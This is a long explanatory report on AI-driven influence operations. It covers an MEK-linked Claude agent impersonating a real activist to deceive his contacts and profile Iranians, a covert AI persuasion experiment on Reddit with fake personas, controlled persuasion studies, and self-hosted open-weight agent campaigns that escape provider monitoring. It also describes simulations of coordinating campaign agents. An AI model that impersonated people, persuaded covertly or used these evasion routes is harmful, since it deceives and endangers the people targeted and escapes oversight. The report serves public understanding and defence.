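The people behind the Malaysian platform, the Bangladeshi videos and the French agency's websites published material and relied on strangers to notice it. Another of the operations disclosed in September 2026 approached people through private messages that seemed to come from someone they knew. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people running the operation worked for the council's official media outlets.

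### An agent that wrote as a real activist

The operators shared a Claude-based agent named Viktor. One of them had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist so it could copy his style, and told it in Persian that it was now him. The operator then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved. The impersonation accounts also sent a fake breaking news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

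The operators also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and used it to profile people inside Iran, grouping them by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. They analysed about 52,000 archived messages and compiled psychological dossiers on dozens of individuals.

Memory matters more in this kind of contact than in public posting. Few readers compare an account's posts with what it wrote a month ago, but a friend soon notices if someone forgets what they discussed last week. Viktor's workspaces kept long-term memory files, so the agent could continue its work without a person directing each session. One operator loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into memory for the others to reuse.

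Personal data can help an operator decide whom to approach and what to talk about. Anthropic thought the groupings were probably meant for tailoring messages, but it did not describe a conversation in which the agent used them. In the library example, the developer's agent might write to a mother while posing as the woman who runs story hour, ask about the child the mother mentioned last month, and falsely claim that the branch will close regardless of the vote. The mother would be more likely to believe the claim because it seemed to come from that woman.

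A model can also help an operator contact people privately in a language the operator doesn't speak. In a separate case, an operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used Claude over several days to approach people in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they came in. The operator wanted paid informants on Uyghur military units, so this was espionage, not an attempt to shape opinion, but an influence operation could use the same method.

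### What people approved and what remains unverified

In the MEK-linked operation, a committee approved material, and content correctors passed it to managers for review. Anthropic inferred from this that someone was probably assigning the work centrally, but it could not verify how much control there was, and the operators' accounts shared no infrastructure. Anthropic did not say whether anyone approved individual replies in the live chats. Human approval of messages was not a safeguard here, because the people giving it were part of the deception.

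Anthropic described the operation as an effort to recruit inside Iran, but reported no recruits. It did not report whether the contacts believed the false headline or changed their views. It also did not explain whether the activist knew what was happening or how the operators reached his contacts. It could not confirm how much authentic engagement the network's public accounts drew.

Some of the harm doesn't depend on persuasion. A file recording someone's politics and past arrests endangers that person if the Iranian authorities obtain it. People who thought they were talking to a friend also hadn't chosen to share their opinions with an organisation that the government treats as an enemy.

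### A covert experiment on Reddit

Conversation records alone cannot show whether this kind of contact changes minds, because some people would have changed their minds anyway. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure the effect on users of r/ChangeMyView who did not know they were in an experiment. In this Reddit forum, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

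Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's semi-automated accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on past delta-winning comments wrote the reply. For each reply, software generated 16 candidates and a judge model selected one.

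The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives these success rates:

| Method | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Post plus the poster's inferred traits | 18% | 13–25% |
| Post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The evidence for the AI's very large advantage over people is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI rates rest on roughly 70 successful replies. People who delete a discussion may also differ from people who stay and award deltas. The team randomised only the AI methods. The human figure came from ordinary forum activity, where people don't choose each reply from 16 drafts, as the AI system did. The researchers did check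 that fast replies, the choice of topic and readability did not explain the gap.

The Decoder reported larger totals of 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, or about 8 deltas per 100 comments. These figures don't necessarily conflict with those in the abstract, which counts one opening reply per post. The larger total may include follow-up comments in the same discussions.

The comparison between the AI methods is more trustworthy, and it is relevant to the Iranian dossiers. Adding personal traits raised the success rate by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Guesses about age and politics are cruder than an archive of somebody's private messages, so better data might still help. But the result is a reason not to assume that profiling makes arguments much more convincing. Profiling may be mainly useful for finding the right people and sounding like someone they know.

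A researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted, so the experiment did not test an agent working alone. The review was supposed to keep harmful or unethical content off the forum. Yet the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. If the review worked as the team described it, a person approved these comments. The invented biographies may also have won some of the deltas, so the results may not measure the strength of the arguments alone.

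The team reported that no forum user said they suspected AI had written the comments. But Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

The researchers decided not to publish after the public outcry, so the full paper never went through journal review. Reddit prepared formal legal demands. The university's ethics committee had made recommendations that the researchers did not follow, and the study's leader received a formal warning, as Retraction Watch reported in *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to ‘stricter review process’*.

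### AI against expert persuaders

Much stronger evidence comes from people who had agreed to take part in research. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

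The AI shifted opinion by about 13 or 14 points more than the control chat did. It beat every group of people the researchers recruited:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
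| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

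An agent posing as an activist in a Telegram chat can't send the activist's friends six instant, essay-length messages without seeming strange, so it would have to give up some of what made the AI in these experiments so effective. It might still argue as well as a coached championship debater, and few operators could hire people that skilled for thousands of conversations.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though the stakes were very low.

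Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions, usually about ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

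### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slower and less obvious form of persuasion. They built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. Another got a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

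The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also translated the results into a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, where the covert version shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the covert shift ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the vote result alone could be zero. The covert effect on the full attitude scale was small but statistically significant.

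Many people in the group never saw the covert chatbot mention basic income, which the researchers had picked because it touches on jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third had seen it come up, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the subject, and the chatbot raised it in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

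That explains only part of the difference. Adjusting for the people who never received the argument roughly doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068, still far below 0.36. The covert messages were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per relevant conversation, against 212 in the open chat. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099, although the researchers warned against treating that comparison as causal.

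A smaller test in the same project helps distinguish the effect of secrecy from that of having few opportunities to persuade. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The subject and survey questions differed from those in the main experiment, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the hidden slant had a clear effect once people were discussing the subject, though getting them to discuss it was harder.

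Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the service was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argued that a company that tried harder to persuade users would be easier to catch and would lose more customers.

### Why a persuasive conversation is not yet a campaign

Researchers provide the AI with willing conversation partners, whom a campaign operator would have to find. Hackenburg and colleagues paid volunteers about £12 an hour to take part in their study. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human, but they had no reason to wonder whether they were being scammed. An operator has to get past the platform's account checks, find someone willing to reply, earn enough trust to continue and keep the person's attention on politics.

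Suppose the developer's forty invented residents send private messages to 10,000 people in the library's town, and 5% of the recipients reply and stay for a full discussion. If each of those 500 conversations had the effect of the open conversation on basic income, support among the 500 people would shift by 21 percentage points, or about 105 people. Across all 10,000, that is a change of roughly 1 percentage point. If the effect then faded as it did in the long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the shift would shrink to about 15 people.

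The 5% is invented, and the result is very sensitive to it. But the calculation shows why an AI can be far better than a professional at persuading someone in a chat and still change few votes across a town. Timing also matters, because an operator who writes to people two days before the ballot doesn't need the effect to last ten months. Even 105 votes could decide a library levy, and Velez and colleagues likewise noted that their small covert effect could matter in a close election.

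The agent impersonating the activist avoided some of these obstacles. The activist's contacts already knew him and presumably expected him to talk about politics, so the agent did not have to win their attention or wait for an opening. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. None of the experiments tested an agent impersonating a trusted friend, so their results may underestimate how persuasive the agent could be in each conversation.

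But exploiting people's trust in someone they know is hard to scale up. Every clone needs a real person with years of posts to copy and a list of contacts to write to, and any of those contacts may ask the real person about a strange message. The headline went to just over 30 people. An operation like this seems better suited to influencing or exposing a small circle of activists than to changing public opinion nationwide.

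### The dispute over slow effects

In October 2026, DiResta still considered the effect of such campaigns on public opinion an open question, and the experiments are consistent with that view. They are strong evidence that a model can argue well, but it is much less clear that a covert campaign can get enough people to listen for long enough.

The opposing worry is that these studies measure the wrong kind of damage. The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research organisation, warned that pervasive AI content breeds confusion and mistrust until audiences may stop believing any source. Some adversaries regard that as an end in itself. On this view, a campaign could succeed without changing anyone's position on a policy, because each fake makes people a little less willing to believe the next true report.

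Campaigns can change what people talk about. In the interview that Jackson and Hendrix published, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren described their Clemson University study of 11 false Russian stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Zelenskyy, and his wife. They counted posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy together with a word, such as "Cartier", that nobody had connected with him before. On average, a story made up about 8% of the conversation about him in the week after it appeared. Linvill argued that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, since politicians may assume it reflects what the public believes. Such counts can include posts that mock or debunk a story, so they don't show how many people believed it.

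There is less evidence that small effects build up over time. Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants weekly and found no detectable effect in any survey and no clear sign of growth. At the end, participants in the covert group trusted the service about as much as everyone else did, though they found it more biased. But the study lasted only eight weeks, and people in that group averaged only two or three conversations in which basic income came up. Someone who encounters fake accounts every day for years could react quite differently.

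People may also start to lose trust only after they learn that some accounts were run by AI. Members of r/ChangeMyView had seen nothing wrong with the AI comments, and some had thanked the accounts for changing their minds. Once the researchers disclosed the experiment, those members had good reason to doubt strangers who described traumatic experiences, including those telling the truth. A survey of opinions on the topics under debate would not measure that change. To measure it, researchers would need to track people's trust in one another for years, in communities that had discovered such accounts and in similar ones that had not.

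## Campaigns run on open-weight models in 2026

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported in "Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns" that AI agents had handled fake accounts for groups in Iran, China and Israel. The agents ran on open-weight models from China, and the campaigns apparently left no records of requests with Anthropic or OpenAI. Those companies could describe many other operations in detail because the operators were customers whose requests they had on record.

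### What the agents reportedly did

Operators deployed hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, according to an article summary by the news agency Anadolu, published in The Express Tribune as *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). The agents opened accounts, filled them with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages and interactions. US officials and researchers considered this one of the first known cases in which agents powered by Chinese models carried out nearly all of an influence campaign, and described the campaigns as relatively crude.

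If that is right, the agents did considerably more than Claude did in the network Anthropic disclosed in 2025, where somebody else had to obtain the accounts. The new campaigns also come closer to the malicious swarms that Schroeder and colleagues defined, since the agents coordinated, worked on several platforms and needed little supervision. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the agents kept long-term memories or changed their behaviour when a post did badly. It is also unclear whether they worked out for themselves how to coordinate, which researchers have studied in simulations, or followed a plan people had given them.

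US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups, and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. Anadolu's summary doesn't give the size, audience or subject of the Chinese campaign. The Iranian campaign and one of the Israeli ones are better documented.

### IntelEye's explanation

The Times identified one of the Israeli companies as IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, IntelEye ran about 1,000 fake accounts to manipulate political discussion ahead of Israel's October election. Its agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The company's government registry entry, the Israel Innovation Authority's *INTELEYE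 LTD*, lists seven employees, which would mean about 140 accounts per employee.

"IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times. He said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, meant to improve detection. IntelEye had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement with posts, with little success.

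The agents in this case therefore did not open the accounts. The purchase also suggests that IntelEye had more trouble getting usable accounts than getting a model to run them. Platforms may have closed the other 9,000, or the seller may have supplied accounts that didn't work.

Posting on both sides of the Netanyahu question is consistent with Sellek's explanation, because a tester has no need to favour a candidate. But a company might also do this to show customers what its software can do, or to inflame an argument. IntelEye has a plausible reason to study fake accounts, since its registry entry lists fraud prevention and counterterrorism among the fields it serves. Still, the accounts commented on a real election, and research can harm the people who read such posts, as the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit showed. The accounts were inauthentic whatever their purpose, but whether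 they formed an influence operation depends on what IntelEye was trying to achieve. The best evidence of that would be its internal records or a warning that it had sent to the platforms.

### The two networks Meta removed

A few weeks earlier, Meta had published its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which covers action it took mainly in the first half of the year. Every deceptive network in the report's influence chapter used generative AI in some way, even if only to make profile photos. Two of these networks are relevant to the Times's story.

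| | Iran-based network | Israel-based network | IntelEye's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts | 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts, plus 4 Facebook Pages | About 1,000 working accounts |
| Audience | United States | Eight countries, including France, Iran and the United States | Israel |
| Followers | About 79,400 on Instagram | About 248,000 on Instagram and 32,500 on Facebook | Not reported |
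| What AI did, according to Meta or the company | Made some of the content | Wrote and posted comments automatically | Controlled accounts and left comments |
| What the Times's sources add | Agents ran the accounts, if this is the same network | No clear match | The aim was to manipulate political discussion |

Meta judged that the Israel-based network was a business that probably worked for several clients. The network set up Instagram accounts and Facebook Pages that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts then replied to their posts with AI-written comments tailored to each post. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". The comments were meant to make the main accounts look popular so that more people would see them. The network spent only about $100 on advertising. Before France's municipal elections, it criticised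 candidates and spread claims about "Islamization". It also attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and a few of its bots joined discussions of New York's mayoral race.

This is Meta's clearest example of automated delivery, but it does not show operators hosting their own model. They connected their software to an AI platform's programming interface, so another company was probably running the model and could have refused the requests or closed the account. Nothing in Meta's report ties the network to IntelEye. Meta named no firm and did not list Israel among the audiences.

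The people behind the Iran-based network posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington and San Diego. They ran meme accounts that criticised Republicans and posted about immigration and the Israel-Palestine conflict. They also tagged journalists and politicians, and proposed joint content to political figures and news outlets by direct message. A Meta spokesperson said in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* that none of those approaches succeeded. Meta estimated the network's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited". It passed details to US law enforcement.

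The Iranian campaign described in the Times closely resembles this network. Its accounts also posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, shared memes, tagged journalists and opposed the Republican Party, and nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of the year. Neither Meta's report nor Anadolu's summary explicitly states that the two are the same, but they very probably are.

Even so, the two descriptions are not equally well supported. Meta examined the accounts and concluded that people in Iran were behind them and that AI had produced some of the content. It did not say that agents ran the network. That claim comes from officials and researchers the Times did not name, who have published nothing an outsider could check. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand, so the network's size doesn't show whether agents ran it.

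The officials may still be right. Meta can see what an account does on Instagram, but it usually can't see whether a person or a program on a computer in Iran decided to do it. An intelligence agency might have seen that computer. Meta also wrote in August that it had not yet seen agents "deployed extensively at scale", which doesn't rule out a small trial. The use of AI-made content is well established, but the public can't yet verify the serious allegation that agents were used in the Iranian case.

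### What investigators found after the elections

On 22 October 2026, five days before Israel's election, the domestic security agency Shin Bet announced that it and two other state bodies had identified foreign influence accounts and got them removed. The announcement, as reported in Israel National News' *Shin Bet busts foreign interference campaign ahead of elections* (2026), did not name a country or platform, describe any message, or say how many accounts there were. Rad's *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that researchers were also warning about Iran-linked accounts posing as Israelis, and thought the riskiest period might come after the polls closed. Nothing in Shin Bet's announcement connects the accounts it acted against to the agents in the Times's story.

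After the vote, Israeli officials disagreed publicly about foreign interference. Shin Bet said suspected foreign operations might involve thousands of people, but offered no evidence (Ettinger, 2026, *Shin Bet warns of vast foreign election funding but presents no evidence*). On 8 November the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, called the vote "the first AI election" and said she knew of no evidence of influence that could have changed the outcome. Investigators had found only isolated incidents (Zimuky, 2026, *Attorney general says no evidence foreign interference swayed election*). Shin Bet also said it had new evidence, but it was unclear whether this could alter the findings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet claims new evidence in election interference probe*. Much of the argument was about foreign money, and a finding on that would provide little evidence of whether automated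 accounts had any effect.

Even less evidence is available on the US midterms of 3 November. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that in mid-October officials feared foreign governments would use AI to plan campaigns against the vote, but that it was not clear any were doing so. Official conclusions can also take a long time to become public. US intelligence agencies finished a classified assessment of the 2024 election in 2025 and found no evidence of successful foreign interference, but the public learned of it only in September 2026, from anonymous sources cited in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). If the agencies treat the midterms the same way, a few weeks of official silence would reveal very little about whether such campaigns took place.

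### What a self-hosted model takes away from the provider

A provider such as Anthropic can monitor requests and ban customers because every request goes through computers it controls. An operator who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer without requests or answers passing through the developer's systems.

Self-hosting a model weakens or removes the provider's controls. Refusals are part of the model's training, so a downloaded model may still refuse at first. But the operator can alter the model's files and try again as often as they like without anyone noticing a pattern. The operators in the Times's story had removed the built-in safety mechanisms, according to אדלסון (2026), in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד*, a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site Ynet. The developer can't monitor how a self-hosted model is used because it receives no data to monitor. It also can't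 ban users, because they don't need accounts. The Bangladeshi operator who spread his work over 29 Claude accounts could have worked without any accounts if he had hosted a model himself.

The developer can't recall an open-weight model's files after publishing them. It might release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. The developer therefore has little influence over misuse after publication, apart from whatever training the operator fails to undo.

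A model's name doesn't show who is hosting it. DeepSeek offers its models both as downloads and as an online service, so a campaign that uses one may or may not have a provider that can intervene. The press accounts present the campaigns as using downloaded models, but for IntelEye they describe only its "work with DeepSeek". An operator who rents computers to run a downloaded model also has a supplier, which could cancel the contract after a complaint but would not ordinarily read the requests. A government with its own machines doesn't need such a supplier.

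Self-hosting also deprives platforms of warnings from model providers. Meta found part of the International Burke Institute operation, a fake think tank run from Russia, after OpenAI shared information about it. Meta then removed 24 accounts and Pages, including Instagram personas whose AI-generated faces appeared in videos. About 200 accounts followed the Instagram personas and about 200 followed the Pages, so the warning may have helped Meta find a network too small to attract attention. If the operators had written their posts with a self-hosted model, OpenAI would have had no customer records on which to base a warning.

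### What platforms can still see

Operators who run an open-weight model themselves don't need a model provider, but they still have to post on a platform to reach its users. For example, a property developer who opposes a town library could run a model on an office computer without outsiders knowing its instructions. Moderators of the town forum could still notice that forty accounts had joined in the same week and replied only to threads about the library.

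Meta relies on this kind of evidence. It wrote that it identified the networks in its report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, and that operators find these hard to mask entirely, even with AI. Behavioural signals are what accounts do, such as when they post and which accounts they support. Technical indicators are traces of the devices, connections and websites behind the accounts. Network analysis is the search for links between accounts that are presented as unrelated.

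Two of Meta's cases show why better writing doesn't necessarily help an operator. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles, but one group of its accounts posted identical messages in very quick succession. A Russian network targeting Hungary had Pages that sat dormant for months, then changed their names at the same time, just before the campaign began. A reader who saw only one article or Page would have had little reason to be suspicious.

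Sometimes the behaviour is also the service a client is paying for. In the "Mother-Child" network, more than a thousand accounts existed largely to make a smaller number look popular. AI could word every comment differently, but the comments still had to appear together under the posts they were promoting. An operator could spread the activity more thinly, but each post would then get less of a boost.

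Platforms can also act before an account has posted anything. In a chapter on fraud, Meta described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts with no posts for software to examine. Someone had mass-produced them in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they looked old enough to trust. The report doesn't link them to politics, but IntelEye's purchase of 10,000 accounts shows that campaigns run by agents may draw on a similar market. Removing such accounts would hinder an operator whichever model they used.

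Meta's case for behavioural detection has an obvious weakness because the company knows that behaviour exposed every network it caught, but not how many others behaved convincingly enough to escape. Detection can also come late. By the time Meta had finished acting against the Israel-based network, about 248,000 accounts were following its Instagram accounts, far too many to be only the network's own bots. A platform that acts too readily on signs of coordination will silence some genuine campaigners.

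### Police, governments and the limits of their reach

Legal action can stop an operator whom a provider cannot, provided that the operator is within a court's jurisdiction. In August Israeli police wrote to companies that specialise in social media promotion, telling them to watch for fake accounts and coordinated campaigns. A firm that helped to conceal its clients could face legal liability, according to Ynet's *Israel Police warns tech firms against election influence operations*. A small company with a registered address and named founders has much more reason to take such a letter seriously than an Iranian state-backed group does.

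Platforms depend partly on governments to share intelligence about foreign groups, and that cooperation was poor in both Israel and the United States. Israel's State Comptroller (2026) found that as of March the country had no comprehensive policy on foreign influence online and no authority in charge of the response. In the United States, sources cited in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its partners in the states and industry. *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (Council on Foreign Relations) reported that the Trump administration had scaled back its efforts against foreign disinformation. These cuts matter more for self-hosted campaigns than for other campaigns. If the officials in the Times's story are right about Iran, intelligence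 agencies learned something about the network that Meta had not reported from its own data.

### Scale and speed

Meta wrote that defenders are ahead for now but probably won't stay ahead indefinitely, and that the next phase of the contest may depend less on the quality of content than on "operational scale and adaptation speed". Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the Times that he expected campaigns led by agents to become more common, and that agents can blend in and look more like human users.

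Influence networks already return after platforms remove them. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta has fought since 2022, stopped its daily activity in late January 2026 and returned in March with a new target, Hungary, ahead of that country's election. AI agents could help such campaigns resume sooner.

When operators rebuild their networks faster, a detection method can achieve much less even if it stays just as accurate. This is why Meta worries about speed even though its methods still work. To take invented figures, suppose a platform needs four weeks to find a network and the operator needs two weeks to build another. Some version of the network is then active two thirds of the time. If agents cut the rebuilding to one day, it is active 28 days out of every 29. The platform would then have to find each new network within two days to bring the share back down to two thirds.

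The sum leaves out the followers a removed network loses. New accounts usually start without any, and agents can produce accounts and comments much faster than they can attract real people. By late 2024 Doppelganger had given up building audiences, apparently because Meta kept removing it. The campaign mostly tried to buy advertisements instead, which Meta's systems typically blocked before anyone saw them. An operator with agents could replace the Israel-based network's 1,044 Instagram accounts fairly quickly, but would find it much harder to replace their 248,000 followers.

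## Simulated campaigns and tests of what models can do alone

US officials said that AI agents had carried out nearly all of an influence campaign, but they published nothing an outsider could check. Researchers can avoid this problem by building their own social network, where they record every post and the instructions behind it. Some fill the network with AI models that play both the campaigners and the public, then study how the campaigners work together and whether the public responds. Others give one model mock social media tools and a campaign to run, then score how much of it the model completes.

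### Ten campaigners among fifty users

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a small network resembling X, run by a team mainly from the University of Southern California and the University of Naples. All 50 users were agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Ten were instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that the other agents didn't know at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts in the 2020 US election. Half of them shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

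Each simulation lasted 50 rounds. In each round, an agent saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half picked at random from the rest. It considered its memory and the response to its earlier posts, then posted, commented, re-shared something, followed someone or stayed silent. The researchers ran each version of the simulation ten times, because a model can behave differently from one run to the next.

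The versions differed in what the ten campaigners knew:

- **Common goal:** each campaigner knew what it was promoting but not who else was promoting it.
- **Known teammates:** each campaigner also had the names of the other nine.
- **Joint planning:** every five rounds, the campaigners also reviewed their results in private and each made three suggestions. A separate agent ranked the suggestions and sent back the five most popular.

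The researchers then measured how closely the campaigners worked together. The scores below run from 0 to 1, except the sentiment score, where higher means more positive.

| Measure within the group | Common goal | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density: share of possible links (comments or re-shares) that existed | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Reciprocity: share of links that ran both ways | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
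| Sentiment of comments to one another | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Similarity of the posts they wrote | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

When campaigners knew who their teammates were, 96% of their re-shares went to teammates, compared with 83% when they knew only the goal. When they planned together, the figure was 95%. Orlando and colleagues concluded that knowing one's teammates worked nearly as well as joint planning.

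That is true of who interacted with whom, but less true of what the campaigners said and promoted. Density and reciprocity were even slightly higher without the planning sessions. Knowing their teammates raised the overlap in the posts campaigners re-shared by 0.03, and planning raised it by a further 0.05. The similarity of their own posts followed the same pattern. In a larger simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them campaigners, the overlap in re-shared posts rose from 0.28 to 0.32 when campaigners knew their teammates, and to 0.40 when they also planned together.

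Better coordination also brought somewhat more re-shares. Ordinary users re-shared the average campaign post 0.75 times when the campaigners knew only the goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates and 1.19 times when they planned together. The number of comments barely changed, and the campaign's audience did not become more varied.

The hashtag results are less reliable. The share of original posts carrying the hashtag rose from 42% to 47% and then 54%. The published paper describes these figures as averages of ten runs, but they and their standard deviations are identical to those in an earlier paper of the same title by Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), which averaged three runs per version. The published figures may therefore still come from the original three runs. The common-goal figure also varied a great deal between runs.

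### Names, and an order to use them

Orlando and colleagues found it remarkable that "simply revealing" the teammates was enough, but in the same prompt that listed the teammates, they also told each agent that it "must actively coordinate" with them and that coordination was "not optional". They never tested listing the teammates without this instruction.

The experiment shows that agents who know their teammates, and have orders to help them, can coordinate without meetings. This still matters to investigators, because a campaign operator could give every agent the same list of teammates at the start and send no further instructions, leaving no stream of commands to intercept. In the experiment, the agents copied whatever was already working. One agent's stated reason for choosing to re-share a post was that several teammates had engaged with it.

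Their coordination was also conspicuous. The campaigners' network was about twice as dense as the ordinary users' once they knew one another, and they were roughly three times as likely to re-share the same content. Meta looks for such links when it searches for connected accounts. But the simulated network had no moderators, and a fifth of its users were campaigners, a far higher proportion than on a real platform. The simulation therefore can't show how long such a group would survive on Facebook, or how easily an investigator would find ten accounts among millions.

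### IO Factory and its campaign-free twin

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a campaign changed the simulated public's opinions. The team includes Schroeder and Cha, who had helped define malicious AI swarms. Their software simulates a population of "civilians", each with a score from 0 to 10 for every opinion under study, such as trust in public institutions.

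The researchers ran each population twice. In the active run, 1,000 campaign agents joined 10,000 civilians. A manager agent, which never posted, read summaries of progress and sent the campaign agents private guidance. The campaign had ten phases, including studying the population, designing narratives, setting up accounts, posting, amplifying and adapting. The baseline run had the same civilians and rules, but no campaign agents or manager.

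The baseline matters because civilians also post and influence one another, so their scores can change even without a campaign. If average trust fell by 0.5 points in the active run and by 0.2 in the baseline, Olejnik and colleagues would attribute the 0.3-point difference to the campaign. They made 13 such comparisons for each of two campaigns.

A post affects a civilian only if the civilian encounters it. A language model acting as a judge then rates the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and its own confidence in the reading. If the post qualifies, the software works out the change in the civilian's score by multiplication:

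change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's update weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

The repetition weight shrinks each time the civilian sees the same post again, down to a set minimum. The researchers choose the update rate for each opinion. As an invented example, suppose persuasiveness is 0.5, trust 0.4, confidence 0.8, the update rate 0.1, and both weights 1. The change is 0.016, so a civilian at 5 would move to 5.016 or 4.984, depending on the direction of the post.

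The campaigns produced these average shifts, compared with the baseline:

| Opinion | Campaign's aim | Shift on the 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in Russia | Raise it | +0.130 |
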